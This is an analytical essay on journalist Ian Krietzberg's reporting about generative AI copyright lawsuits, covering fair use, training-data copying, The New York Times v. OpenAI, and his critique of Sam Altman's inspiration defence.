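# Ian Krietzberg's reporting on generative AI copyright lawsuits and training data

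## Krietzberg's work and the legal question he covers

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence. Roush reports in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, that he graduated from the College of New Jersey and covered technology and trending news as a staff writer at TheStreet, a financial news site. He was then editor-in-chief of The Deep View, a daily AI newsletter, and host of its podcast until May 2025. By late June he had joined Puck, a subscription news company that covers Wall Street, Washington, Silicon Valley and Hollywood, where he is AI correspondent and writes the twice-weekly AI newsletter The Hidden Layer. *A.I. Panic Disorder* (2025), a Puck podcast episode, billed him as Puck's "newest author". Across these jobs he has covered the dispute over whether companies may train generative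 AI on copyrighted work without the owners' permission, which has led authors, artists and The New York Times to sue.

On his portfolio site, Krietzberg calls himself "devoted to sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype". He described his approach more fully to Talking Points, a newsletter from JSA+Partners. *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism* (Roush, 2026) reprinted part of that account in March 2026. When a company makes a claim, Krietzberg asks whether there is evidence for it, and "the conversation can start and stop there." He often turns to academics who have studied the same questions for decades. He keeps AI out of his own work, including drafting and summarising documents, because he distrusts any tool that takes him away from a primary source.

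This is Krietzberg's own description of his method, and how closely he follows it can only be checked against his articles. The method also suits some questions better than others. Evidence can settle whether a model can reproduce a page of a novel, but whether a company broke the law by copying the novel depends on how a judge weighs facts that both sides may accept. Academic lawyers can only predict how the judge will rule.

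The public record of Krietzberg's reporting is uneven because he wrote in very different formats. At TheStreet he wrote short news reports that open with a few bullet points and often rely on an interview with a named expert. One report on the AI boom, which he lists in his portfolio, pairs the investor Gene Munster's forecast of a bull market lasting three to five years with the researcher Gary Marcus's view that the bubble could burst within one. Krietzberg's own opinion is hard to find in a piece like that, although a headline such as "No, Elon Musk, AI self-awareness is not 'inevitable'" makes it clear.

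Krietzberg had more room at The Deep View, a newsletter that advertises itself as a free five-minute read with more than 450,000 readers. Its archive has issues under his name from July 2024. The issue of 16 April 2025, *Sam Altman's copyright defense is that GenAI is basically human*, is a fair example. (Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.) It has an item about a Google model trained on dolphin sounds, an advert for a website builder, a report on tariffs and venture capital, lists of links and reader polls. The main article begins as news and turns into a first-person essay, but Krietzberg's own judgements appear well before that turn, so anyone who cites the newsletter has to separate the reporting from the argument.

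Most of Krietzberg's work for Puck is paywalled. Non-subscribers can see headlines on his Puck page and the opening lines of some articles in his portfolio, but they can't learn what he argued from a headline such as "Sam Altman's Legal Turing Test." Eriq Gardner writes a separate Puck newsletter on media and entertainment law, so he may well have written some of its coverage of copyright suits. The best public evidence of Krietzberg's own views therefore comes from The Deep View, and there is less of it after May 2025.

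### Where the copies are made

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it publicly, and prepare derivative works such as translations. Anyone who copies original parts of the work without permission infringes, unless a defence applies. Building a chatbot involves copying at several points, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) covers in order. The office advises Congress and the courts, but judges do not have to adopt its reading of the law. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the report's release and reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).

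To train a model on a novel that is still in copyright, a developer first has to obtain the text, and downloading it from any source makes a copy. The developer can license the book, scrape text from websites with automated tools, download a dataset that someone else has assembled, or use a shadow library, a website that distributes pirated books. Developers often describe their training data (the text, images, music or video a model learns statistical patterns from) as "publicly available", which may mean only that it is on the internet. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, included both Wikipedia and Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

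Storing and preparing the data creates more copies. The developer converts files to other formats, filters out low-quality material, strips repeated text (sometimes including the author's name) and merges small datasets into large ones. Some developers deliberately repeat sources they value, and the finished Pile contains multiple copies of documents from Books3. Most people who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed, or did not dispute, that these early steps involve the right of reproduction. The steps still involve that right if the developer later deletes the files.

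Before training, a language model's weights are a large set of random numbers. The developer copies the dataset to fast storage, and software runs passages through the model in batches. The software compares the model's predictions with the real text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer. During this process, pieces of the novel pass through the computer's memory. Whether those short-lived copies last long enough to count legally as copies depends on the hardware and software.

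People disagree more sharply about whether the finished model contains the novel. Google told the office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. One argument for their view is that models are much smaller than their training data. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set contains some 80,000 gigabytes of images.

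But statistical patterns can capture a specific sentence. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 model on Noam Chomsky's famous grammatical but meaningless sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and it assigned each later word more than 90%. The office reasoned that if a model can reproduce a work that wasn't in the prompt, the weights must contain the work in some form. It saw a strong argument that copying such weights also copies the work. It is less clear how often this happens. Meta cited a study that found a memorisation rate of about 1% in one language model. The office answered that 1% may not be trivial, since the study's dataset, the Pile, holds more than 200 million documents.

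The last stage is output, when the model produces text in response to a user's request. This text sometimes closely matches passages in the training data, which is usually called regurgitation. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from a database or search engine when the user asks a question and passes them to the model. This makes further copies, possibly of articles that were never in the training set, and it particularly worries news publishers.

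An input claim concerns the copies a developer makes while building the model. The novel's copyright owner can bring one even if no user ever sees a line of the book. An output claim concerns what the model produces, and the owner has more to prove. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, an overview which the Congressional Research Service wrote for members of Congress and updated in November 2026, gives a two-part test. The program must actually have copied the work, and the output must be "substantially similar" to it. Evidence that the novel was in the training set helps prove copying because it shows access. Proving similarity requires comparing the two texts under a standard that courts have worded in several ways.

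Copyright protects particular works but generally not style. A chatbot that writes a new sea story in a novelist's style does not necessarily infringe, although the novelist may still have an input claim over the copy used for training. A filter that stops a chatbot from reproducing its training text reduces the risk of output claims, but the work has already been downloaded, so an input claim may remain. Krietzberg used this distinction at TheStreet, where he opened an interview with the head of Photoroom, a company with image-generation tools, by mentioning copyright concerns "both in the input and output of generative AI tools", as his portfolio shows.

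### Fair use, applied to one novel

Fair use is the main defence to input claims. It is a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and the party that did the copying has to prove that it applies. Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, for instance whether it is fiction or fact;
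3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part is to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The list is not exhaustive, and judges weigh the factors together, case by case. Suppose a company downloads the whole novel from a shadow library, adds it to a training set with thousands of other books and sells subscriptions to the resulting chatbot, which never repeats the novel's text. In the conference talk *Generative AI*, Samuelson (2025) set out the arguments that copyright owners and AI companies make on each factor, and nearly all of them apply to this example.

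The argument about purpose is over whether the use is transformative. A transformative use has a new purpose or character, which weighs in favour of fair use. Courts had earlier accepted Google's database of scanned books on this ground, because people could use the search index to find out what was in a book but saw only snippets of it. The AI company argues similarly that the novelist wrote a story for people to read, while the company wants the patterns in its language. The novelist answers that the company made exact copies, took them from pirates and sells a product that can write fiction.

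The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, that the difference in purpose between a new use and the original work is "a matter of degree" and that judges must weigh it against other considerations. The Court examined only the portrait's licensing to a magazine, not Warhol's creation of it decades earlier. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that different uses within AI development need separate consideration. A company might therefore have a good defence for initial training and a worse one for retrieval. In a passage that IPWatchdog quoted, the office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative".

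The nature of the work favours the novelist, since copyright protects fiction more strongly than fact-heavy writing. AI companies reply that they use books only as data, not for their expression. That argument is harder to defend if a developer chose books for how they are written, and the Pile paper lists "coherent storytelling" among the reasons for including Books3.

The third fair use factor is the amount copied. The company copied entire works, probably several times over, which at first sight weighs about as heavily against it as this factor can. But a court can ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, and a company that wants its model to follow a plot across three hundred pages can argue that excerpts would not be enough. It can also argue that none of the text reaches the public, which the Copyright Office also considers under this factor.

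The remaining factor is market harm, which the Supreme Court has called the most important. Lost sales are difficult to show here because nobody can read the novel through the chatbot. The novelist might claim a lost licence fee instead. Samuelson points to a well-known circularity in that claim, because an owner's willingness to sell a licence does not prove that the company needed one. AI companies also say that licensing on the necessary scale is impossible, since they would have to find and pay an enormous number of authors.

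Under another theory of harm, market dilution, a flood of competing AI output damages the market for human work even when no single output copies it. The novelist, for example, would lose readers to thousands of machine-written sea stories. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Copyright Office thinks dilution may weigh against fair use and that some scholars have criticised the idea. The disagreement matters here because without dilution the novelist has little to argue under the fourth factor except the licence fee.

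The novelist and the company could agree on every fact above and still expect opposite rulings, because much depends on how a judge describes the purpose of the copying. Taking the whole book looks reasonable if the purpose was to capture patterns of language, and the new sea stories then look like ordinary competition. If the purpose was to manufacture fiction for sale, the same download looks like a rival taking the novelist's work without permission. Both sides also appeal to wider consequences. The Association of American Publishers told the Copyright Office that a general rule of fair use would force authors and publishers to subsidise AI development, while the investment firm a16z warned that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" it.

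Small changes to the example would also shift the balance. A company that bought the novel would not have to justify using a pirated copy. A university laboratory that trained a model on factual works and sold nothing would have a stronger case on the first two fair use factors and probably on the fourth. Samuelson expects the analysis to differ for nonprofit researchers, but noted in November 2025 that virtually all the US suits were against large technology companies, and that those companies have no incentive to argue for the distinction.

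## Reporting on the first lawsuits, 2023 to early 2025

By March 2024, when Krietzberg was covering AI for TheStreet, artists, authors and The New York Times had all sued AI companies over training data. One page of his portfolio lists twenty of his TheStreet reports, and none has a headline about those suits. Only one mentions copyright in its opening lines, an interview with the head of Photoroom, a French photo-editing company. He used the lawsuits there as background to questions about the company's own data, so his reporting from this period is more useful for understanding how he handled the issue than for learning about any one case.

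### The artists and the authors

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz were the first to sue. In January 2023 they filed a lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, the rival generator Midjourney, and the online gallery DeviantArt. Fortune (2023) reported that they accused the companies of ingesting huge numbers of images, which is an input claim, and of producing derivative ones, which is an output claim. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet told Fortune (2024) that Midjourney had obviously copied a lot of material and that the key question was fair use. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright claims go ahead. Copyhype (2024), a copyright blog, linked to a headline that called the ruling a "major win" for the artists. Humanoid Liability, a website on AI and the law, lists the case as still proceeding on those claims.

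Authors followed that summer. Fortune (2023) reported in July that the comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Paul Tremblay and others had brought class actions, suits on behalf of everyone in the same position, against OpenAI and Meta. In September the Authors Guild and 17 writers, including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, also sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had copied their fiction wholesale and fed it into its language models, according to Steptoe's *Authors Guild and 17 Well-Known Authors Claim OpenAI Infringes Their Copyrighted Works*. They want damages and "a fair licensing regime", according to their lawyers in Lieff Cabraser's *Authors' Rights Class Action Against OpenAI*. Such a regime would presumably let OpenAI keep running its models but make it pay for the books.

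OpenAI answered the Silverman and Tremblay suits by arguing that the authors "misconceive the scope of copyright" and overlook exceptions such as fair use, Italie reported for the Associated Press. A California judge dismissed parts of the authors' case in February 2024, the law firm Troutman noted, citing Reuters. The ruling was a limited victory for OpenAI because the company had not asked the judge to dismiss the central claim, that it copied the books to train its models. The authors' suits against OpenAI have been part of a single New York proceeding with the Times case since April 2025.

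### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, on 27 December 2023. Two of its own reporters, Grynbaum and Mac (2023), wrote that it was the first major American media organisation to sue the companies over its written work. The paper alleged that they had used millions of its articles to train chatbots that now compete with it. Fortune (2023) reported that it also accused Microsoft of copying articles verbatim for the Bing search engine.

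The Times's complaint differed from the authors' in its evidence of regurgitation. The paper's lawyers attached a hundred examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reproduced long passages of Times articles almost word for word. Each example is an alleged infringing copy. If the examples hold up, they also help the paper show that its articles were in the training data and that the model retained some of their text. They could support a claim of market harm too, since a reader who can get an article from a chatbot has less reason to subscribe.

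TheBlaze reported that The New York Times had asked the court to order the "destruction" of every GPT or other language model built with its articles, along with the training sets that contained them. The Times also wanted money, and was still seeking "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages" in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026). Actual damages compensate for proven losses, while statutory damages require no proof of loss and range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With so many articles at issue, the total could be enormous.

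OpenAI replied in a blog post on 8 January 2024 that training on publicly available material is fair use and that regurgitation was a rare bug it was working to eliminate. It also accused the Times of having "intentionally manipulated prompts" and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", as Fortune (2024) reported. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead counsel, answered that OpenAI had just conceded that it used the paper's work to build ChatGPT. In its February motion to dismiss parts of the suit, OpenAI claimed that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products.

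The New York Times' lawyers responded on 11 March with *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which described OpenAI's business model as "built on mass copyright infringement". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported their argument that no hacking had taken place, because the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to make GPT-4 produce the rest.

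Both accounts of the prompts could be largely true. Pasting in the opening of an article takes no technical skill, but few people would do it to read the news, especially if they didn't already have the article. OpenAI's lawyer Joseph Gratz claimed at a January 2025 hearing that the examples had emerged only after many thousands of queries. "This isn't a document retrieval system," he said, as quoted in Michigan Public's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025).

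If Gratz is right, the Times has a weaker case that ChatGPT's output takes away its readers. Its case for contributory infringement, which is liability for helping others infringe, is also weaker, since the only infringing users may be the paper's own testers. But the point about prompts doesn't affect the input claim, which depends on fair use.

Some commentators ignored that claim. The day after the Times sued, the author Daniel Jeffries wrote that it had "a near zero probability of winning", arguing that copyright only stops people from selling exact or near-exact copies. His post drew 885,000 views. Timothy B. Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann disputed it in Understanding AI's *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI* and urged AI developers to take the suits seriously. The Times had a case even under Jeffries's narrow rule, because it claimed to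 have found near-exact copies.

On 26 March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the suit but let the main infringement claims go forward, according to Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). His decision also covered suits by the New York Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The Southern District of New York (2025) released his full opinion on 4 April. Stein allowed the claims over training and contributory infringement to proceed, but he dismissed a claim of unfair competition and rejected the Center for Investigative Reporting's argument that ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles infringed its copyright.

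This was a real but limited victory for the newspapers. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Stein therefore did not decide whether training is fair use or whether the Times had prompted ChatGPT unfairly. OpenAI asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed that September.

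### The Photoroom interview

Krietzberg's interview with Matthieu Rouif, Photoroom's co-founder and chief executive, came out on 12 March 2024, the day after the Times answered OpenAI's motion. Photoroom had started in 2019 with an app that removes the background from photos. It had just raised $43 million and launched editing tools built on its own image model. In TheStreet's *PhotoRoom CEO on the critical ways it isn't like OpenAI or Midjourney* (2024), Krietzberg used the lawsuits to introduce the company. He saw "a fundamental debate" at their centre over whether it is fair to train commercial products on people's work without crediting, paying or asking them.

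That is a wider question than fair use. The four factors don't include credit, and a judge could find a use lawful that an artist still considers unjust. Krietzberg started with fairness in the everyday sense, which gave the creators' complaint more weight than a summary of the legal arguments would have. He covered the law further down in a few sentences, writing that copyright law had "yet to be settled" on AI and that OpenAI "has never disputed its use of copyrighted material", relying instead on fair use.

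This was a sound summary for March 2024. No US court had yet ruled on whether training generative AI was fair use. OpenAI had also been open about the general practice of training on copyrighted material. It told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" (quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims it is Impossible to Train AI Without Using Copyrighted Content*, 2024).

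Krietzberg also asked about Photoroom's dataset. Rouif said it consisted of public images, images that users had agreed to provide, and images from photographers. "We buy millions of images directly from photographers," he said. He would not disclose how much Photoroom had spent on them, saying only that training a model costs tens of millions and that the images account for "a fraction of that". Krietzberg reported this refusal and noted that Rouif had also not explained the model's size or the specifics of the training set. His readers could therefore see that Photoroom gave no figure anyone could check for its most attractive claim, that it pays photographers.

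But he did not question a more important gap in Rouif's account of the "public images". These carry the legal risk because they may still be in copyright, whereas photographers who sold their pictures and users who agreed to share theirs are unlikely to sue. In the published interview, Rouif does not say what share of the dataset the public images made up, where Photoroom found them or whether their owners had agreed. Photoroom's use of those images may have differed little from the practices of the companies in the headline.

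Rouif also argued that infringing output was less of a problem for Photoroom than for text-to-image generators. He said Photoroom's customers, mostly small businesses, upload a photo of the product they want to sell, and the model only adds a setting and props. "That limits a lot what the problem could be," he said. This is a reasonable answer about output, but it leaves open whether Photoroom could lawfully copy the public images for training. Krietzberg could have pointed this out, since he had separated input from output at the top of the piece.

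Krietzberg gave Rouif most of the space and quoted no photographers or copyright lawyers. The only other person he quoted was Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, who wanted developers to be liable for harm done with their models and compared them to someone who accidentally dumps a new chemical in Lake Erie. Rouif disagreed, saying that a computer maker isn't responsible for how people use the computer. Krietzberg ended the article with the two views and didn't choose between them.

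Thirteen months later, Rouif gave a little more detail, putting Photoroom's total spending on training data at millions of euros, according to Tech.eu's *We have spent "millions" on AI training data, says Photoroom CEO* (2025). That fits what he had told Krietzberg, but it is still only an order of magnitude. He again listed publicly available data among the company's sources.

### Three headlines at The Deep View

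By autumn 2024, Krietzberg was writing The Deep View almost every weekday. Three issues under his name have headlines about copyright policy or rulings, but the newsletter's archive pages show only headlines and dates, not whom he quoted or what he concluded.

The Deep View of 3 October 2024 was headlined "German court dismisses copyright lawsuit", almost certainly a reference to a Hamburg Regional Court ruling from six days earlier. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. Krietzberg had mentioned its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, in the Photoroom interview because Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photos to check whether it matched its description. The court held that a German exception for scientific research covered the download, and a higher court in Hamburg rejected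 Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. The ruling is of little help to OpenAI or Midjourney in the American cases, because Germany has specific exceptions where US law has fair use, and because the case concerned a non-profit assembling a dataset, which happens before any company trains a model on it.

On 16 December Krietzberg's headline in The Deep View was "UK considers upending copyright law in favor of AI companies". The British government opened a consultation on AI and copyright the next day. Its preferred option would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. "Upending" was a fair word because British law allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, and the change would have required owners to object if they wanted to protect their work. "In favor of AI companies" was closer to the critics' view,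 since ministers had paired the proposal with a promise to make developers more open about their training data. The government dropped the opt-out plan as its preferred option in March 2026.

On 31 January 2025, The Deep View ran the headline "US Copyright Office weighs in (sort of) on AI". Two days earlier, the office had published the second part of its study of AI, which deals with whether anyone can own the copyright in AI output. The office concluded that a person who only types prompts generally cannot, although people can still claim what they add themselves, for example by editing or arranging the material. "Sort of" suits the report because it did not address training, the issue in the lawsuits. The office left that for the third part, which it released that May.

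## His April 2025 argument against Sam Altman's defence

Krietzberg made his fullest freely available argument about copyright in the Deep View issue of 16 April 2025. Five days earlier, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had interviewed Altman at the TED2025 conference. Anderson had asked an OpenAI image generator to imagine Charlie Brown thinking of himself as an AI, and he showed the audience the resulting cartoon. He said it looked "at first glance" like "IP theft" and suggested that OpenAI had no deal with the Peanuts estate. A few people clapped. Altman answered, "You can clap about that all you want," and added, "Enjoy," according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025).

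Krietzberg, who reported this exchange, wrote that Altman also wanted a new economic model for creative work and argued that people have long taken inspiration from one another, "so generative AI models should be allowed to do the same". Krietzberg called this argument a common talking point that "doesn't hold much water".

The clause about models is Krietzberg's inference. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Sam Altman gets defensive when asked about "IP Theft"* (2025) includes a transcript of the exchange. Altman said that people take inspiration, that "you can't copy someone else's work", and that it is hard to say how much inspiration is too much. He never said that a model has the same rights as a person. He came closest when he described a musician who writes a song after a lifetime of listening and can't say how much of it came from a song heard at age 11. But he was explaining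 why it would be hard to calculate artists' shares under Anderson's proposal, which would pay them part of the subscription revenue for each answer that drew on their work.

Other executives had made the argument more directly. In December 2022 Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, asked whether a person may look at someone else's picture, learn from it and make a similar one. "Obviously, it's allowed for people," he said, as quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *Are A.I. Image Generators Violating Copyright Laws?* Krietzberg was therefore right that the comparison was at least two years old, and his objections fit Holz better than Altman.

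Krietzberg also left out the part of the interview about consent. Altman said OpenAI's image generator refuses requests for the style of a living artist, though it will imitate a studio or an art movement. He liked the idea of letting artists opt in and earn money when users ask for their style. The researcher Gary Marcus was unimpressed by Altman's performance overall, and recalled in *Sam Altman's attitude problem* that Altman had once told the US Senate that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used".

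Altman's concessions would have complicated Krietzberg's account, but they don't address his main complaint. They concern output in a named artist's style, and copyright mostly doesn't protect style. An artist who declined to opt in would keep their name out of the prompts, but their pictures could still be in the training data.

The cartoon was harder for Altman to defend than either man acknowledged. US copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as individual drawings, so a recognisable Charlie Brown involves more than style. Altman's own rule against copying someone else's work might well cover the cartoon. Krietzberg could have made this point briefly, but he moved on to discuss inspiration in general.

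### The legal claims

Krietzberg first accuses developers of training their models on books, articles, artwork and music without paying the people who made them, or even telling them. This was broadly true of the creators who had sued. By April 2025 OpenAI had licensing deals with some publishers, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, but individual novelists and illustrators had seldom been offered one.

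As an ethical complaint, the charge doesn't depend on any court ruling, but it is incomplete as a legal one because fair use excuses some copying without permission or payment. For example, a critic who quotes a novel in a hostile review doesn't have to warn the novelist. Krietzberg therefore needs to argue separately that training falls outside fair use, but he offers little support for that claim.

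Krietzberg assessed the state of the law, calling the fair use defence "murky at best" and far from vindicated. He wrote that the Copyright Office had not yet given its view on training and that none of the lawsuits had reached a conclusion, though many important ones had survived motions to dismiss. His statement about the Copyright Office was correct but went out of date about three weeks later. His statement about the lawsuits needs to be checked against a ruling two months earlier in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence.

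Ross was a start-up that wanted to build a search engine for legal research. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused to license its material to Ross. Ross then bought training data from another company, LegalEase, as memos that paired legal questions with good and bad answers. Lawyers had written the memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. On 11 February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence.

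Two of the four fair use factors favoured Ross, because the headnotes involved little creativity and Ross's users never saw them. But Bibas gave more weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw, and Bibas found that the copying could also harm a potential market for AI training data.

Krietzberg's sentence is, strictly speaking, correct. The case was not over, because Bibas had left some questions for a trial and, in early April, cleared the way for an appeal. Krietzberg was also writing about creators' suits against the makers of generative AI. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write text, and Bibas noted that his ruling covered only non-generative AI.

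Even so, Krietzberg left out that an American judge had already ruled against a developer, finding that its use of copyrighted text to train an AI product was not fair use. A reader of the newsletter could easily conclude that no judge had yet decided the question. The omission weakened his own argument, since the ruling was the best evidence then available that the defence could fail. It was far from decisive, because a novelist suing OpenAI would have to show why a general-purpose chatbot resembles a search engine built to replace Westlaw, and OpenAI would say that it doesn't.

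Krietzberg then wrote that OpenAI and Google had begun lobbying the government to write copyright exemptions for AI training into law, "in the interest, of course, of national security". Both companies had sent proposals that March to the White House, which was collecting ideas for an AI action plan. OpenAI warned that the United States could lose its lead to China if American developers lost fair use access to copyrighted material while Chinese developers kept their access. OpenAI described its request as preserving fair use, so it would probably have objected to the word "exemption".

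The lobbying doesn't necessarily mean that the companies expected to lose in court. The potential damages are so large that even a company that thinks it will probably win has reason to want the risk removed. Krietzberg's sarcasm about national security is easier to defend. If the government wants American models trained on novels, it could let developers use the books and still require them to pay.

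Krietzberg's last legal claim is about policy. Elon Musk and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had just called for the deletion of "all IP law". Krietzberg replied that intellectual property law makes generative AI only "slightly more costly" to produce, and that it clearly fosters innovation. He cited a brief that Google had filed the day before in the Justice Department's monopoly suit. Google wrote that without protection for intellectual property, "there exists little reason to invest in developing software".

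The quotation is well chosen because it shows a company asking for strong protection of its own work while it trains models on other people's. But it doesn't establish that Google contradicted itself, since fair use is part of copyright law and a company can want both strong protection and fair use. Google had relied on both before. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java code when it copied them to build the Android operating system. A litigant's brief also isn't good evidence about innovation in general. Google wanted to protect its technology from the remedies in that suit, so it had a strong incentive to argue that protection encourages investment.

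"Slightly more costly" is also an awkward claim for someone on the creators' side. If licences added only slightly to a developer's costs, each of the millions of writers, artists and musicians sharing the money would get very little. Paying them all a decent income would cost developers considerably more, and the companies' objection would then deserve a more serious answer.

### Inspiration and the 2023 project

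The rest of the essay is about two words that Altman used on stage, inspiration and democratisation. On inspiration, Krietzberg drew on a 2023 project, presumably from his time at TheStreet, in which he had asked experts in AI, psychology, creativity and art how human and machine creativity differ. He summarises their views in the newsletter without naming or quoting them.

Krietzberg concluded from the project that human creativity often results from "truly random brain activity", while generative models "are bound by their training data" and struggle to extrapolate beyond it. In his view, a composer not only twists a melody they have heard but also combines it with their own experiences and emotions. One researcher told him that art is fundamentally about finding a way to express such inner experiences, to which Krietzberg added that "algorithms don't have inner experiences".

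Randomness is the weakest of these distinctions, because generative models use it too. A chatbot usually chooses each word by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise. Krietzberg's description of the brain also seems too simple. BrainFacts' *How Will AI Affect the Arts?* describes creative work as a collaboration between the frontal cortex, which plans and evaluates, and the default mode network, which lets the mind wander towards new solutions. Researchers think this mixture of intention and idle thought makes human creativity unique. That account still separates people from models, but by this mixture rather than by randomness.

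The claim about training data was more plausible, at least in April 2025. According to Nautilus' *AI Art Is Human Art*, some studies have found that generative models are poor at making original images, especially with little human input, although AI has scored higher than people on certain standardised tests of verbal creativity.

Mathematics has since produced strong evidence against the general claim. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart on a plane grows only slightly faster than the number of points, however a large number of points is arranged. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). That July, the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026)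 discussed another AI-assisted result, a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao observed that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

The models could not have found either answer in their training data, because nobody had known it. A defender of Krietzberg could reply that the proofs recombine methods from the literature, but human mathematicians work that way too, and so does the composer in his example, who starts from a melody they have heard. "Bound by their training data" therefore can't mean that models are unable to produce anything new.

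A narrower version of his claim, limited to art, is easier to defend. A proof is either valid or not, so a developer can train a model on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. There is no comparable check for whether a story captures what it was like to lose a parent. Success in geometry is little evidence of whether models can write such a story, and no evidence of whether they have experiences to express.

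Krietzberg treats that last question as settled. Many people would agree with him, although philosophers still argue over what could give a machine an inner life and how anyone would know. His view of art is also open to dispute, and Altman had put the opposite view on stage moments before the applause. He said there was no way to know whether the model was really thinking what it had put in the Charlie Brown cartoon or had just seen it many times in training, and asked, "if you can't tell the difference, how much do you care?" On this view the audience decides what a picture is worth, whereas Krietzberg thinks much of its worth lies in what the artist put into it.

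If Krietzberg is right about all of this, he has shown that the comparison with human inspiration is bad, which is worth showing if executives keep using it, but he hasn't shown that training infringes copyright. Legal scholars do take an interest in the psychology. *Video kills the radio star* (Mazzi and Fasciana, 2024), for example, examines the cognitive processes behind human and artificial creativity as part of the copyright debate. But the fair use factors deal with what the company copied, why it did so and what happened to the market. A court could therefore consider the training transformative even if it found that a model works nothing like a brain, or decide that the company should have paid for the books even if it found the two very similar.

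A simpler legal reply to the comparison requires no view on creativity. A person who reads a library book and remembers the plot has made no copy in the legal sense, while a company that trains a model on the same book has made several on its own servers. Being inspired by the book wouldn't excuse a person for downloading it from a shadow library either. Krietzberg could have made this argument, since he had separated input from output in his Photoroom interview a year earlier. The comparison did eventually matter in court, where two federal judges in California disagreed about it within days of each other that June.

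### Democratisation

Altman had said that access to creativity was becoming "incredibly democratized". Krietzberg answered that people made art when they lived in caves, and that pencils, the printing press and Apple's music program GarageBand had each made art or its distribution more accessible without fundamentally changing the creative process. He argued that generative AI adds a long chain of expensive hardware and software meant to skip that process. He expected it to consolidate the business, with a few developers selling subscriptions to "cheap, passable, but instantaneous" content in place of an ecosystem that pays millions of people to create.

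The point about expensive hardware is not very convincing. Printing presses were expensive too, and GarageBand requires an Apple device. A chatbot user needs only a phone or a browser, and the developer pays for the data centre. Someone who can't draw can now illustrate a birthday card, and it seems unreasonable to deny that this widens access to something. Krietzberg would say that the person has gained access to pictures but still hasn't made any art.

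In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee found that text-to-image tools significantly raised creative productivity over time. The most novel artworks became more novel in subject matter, but the average artwork became less novel. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser ran an online experiment in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative than the ones people wrote unaided, but they were also more similar to one another.

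Researchers at Georgetown University found something similar in more than 370,000 college admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a wider range of words but often contained fewer original ideas. This comparison over time is weaker evidence of causation than Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but the two results are consistent.

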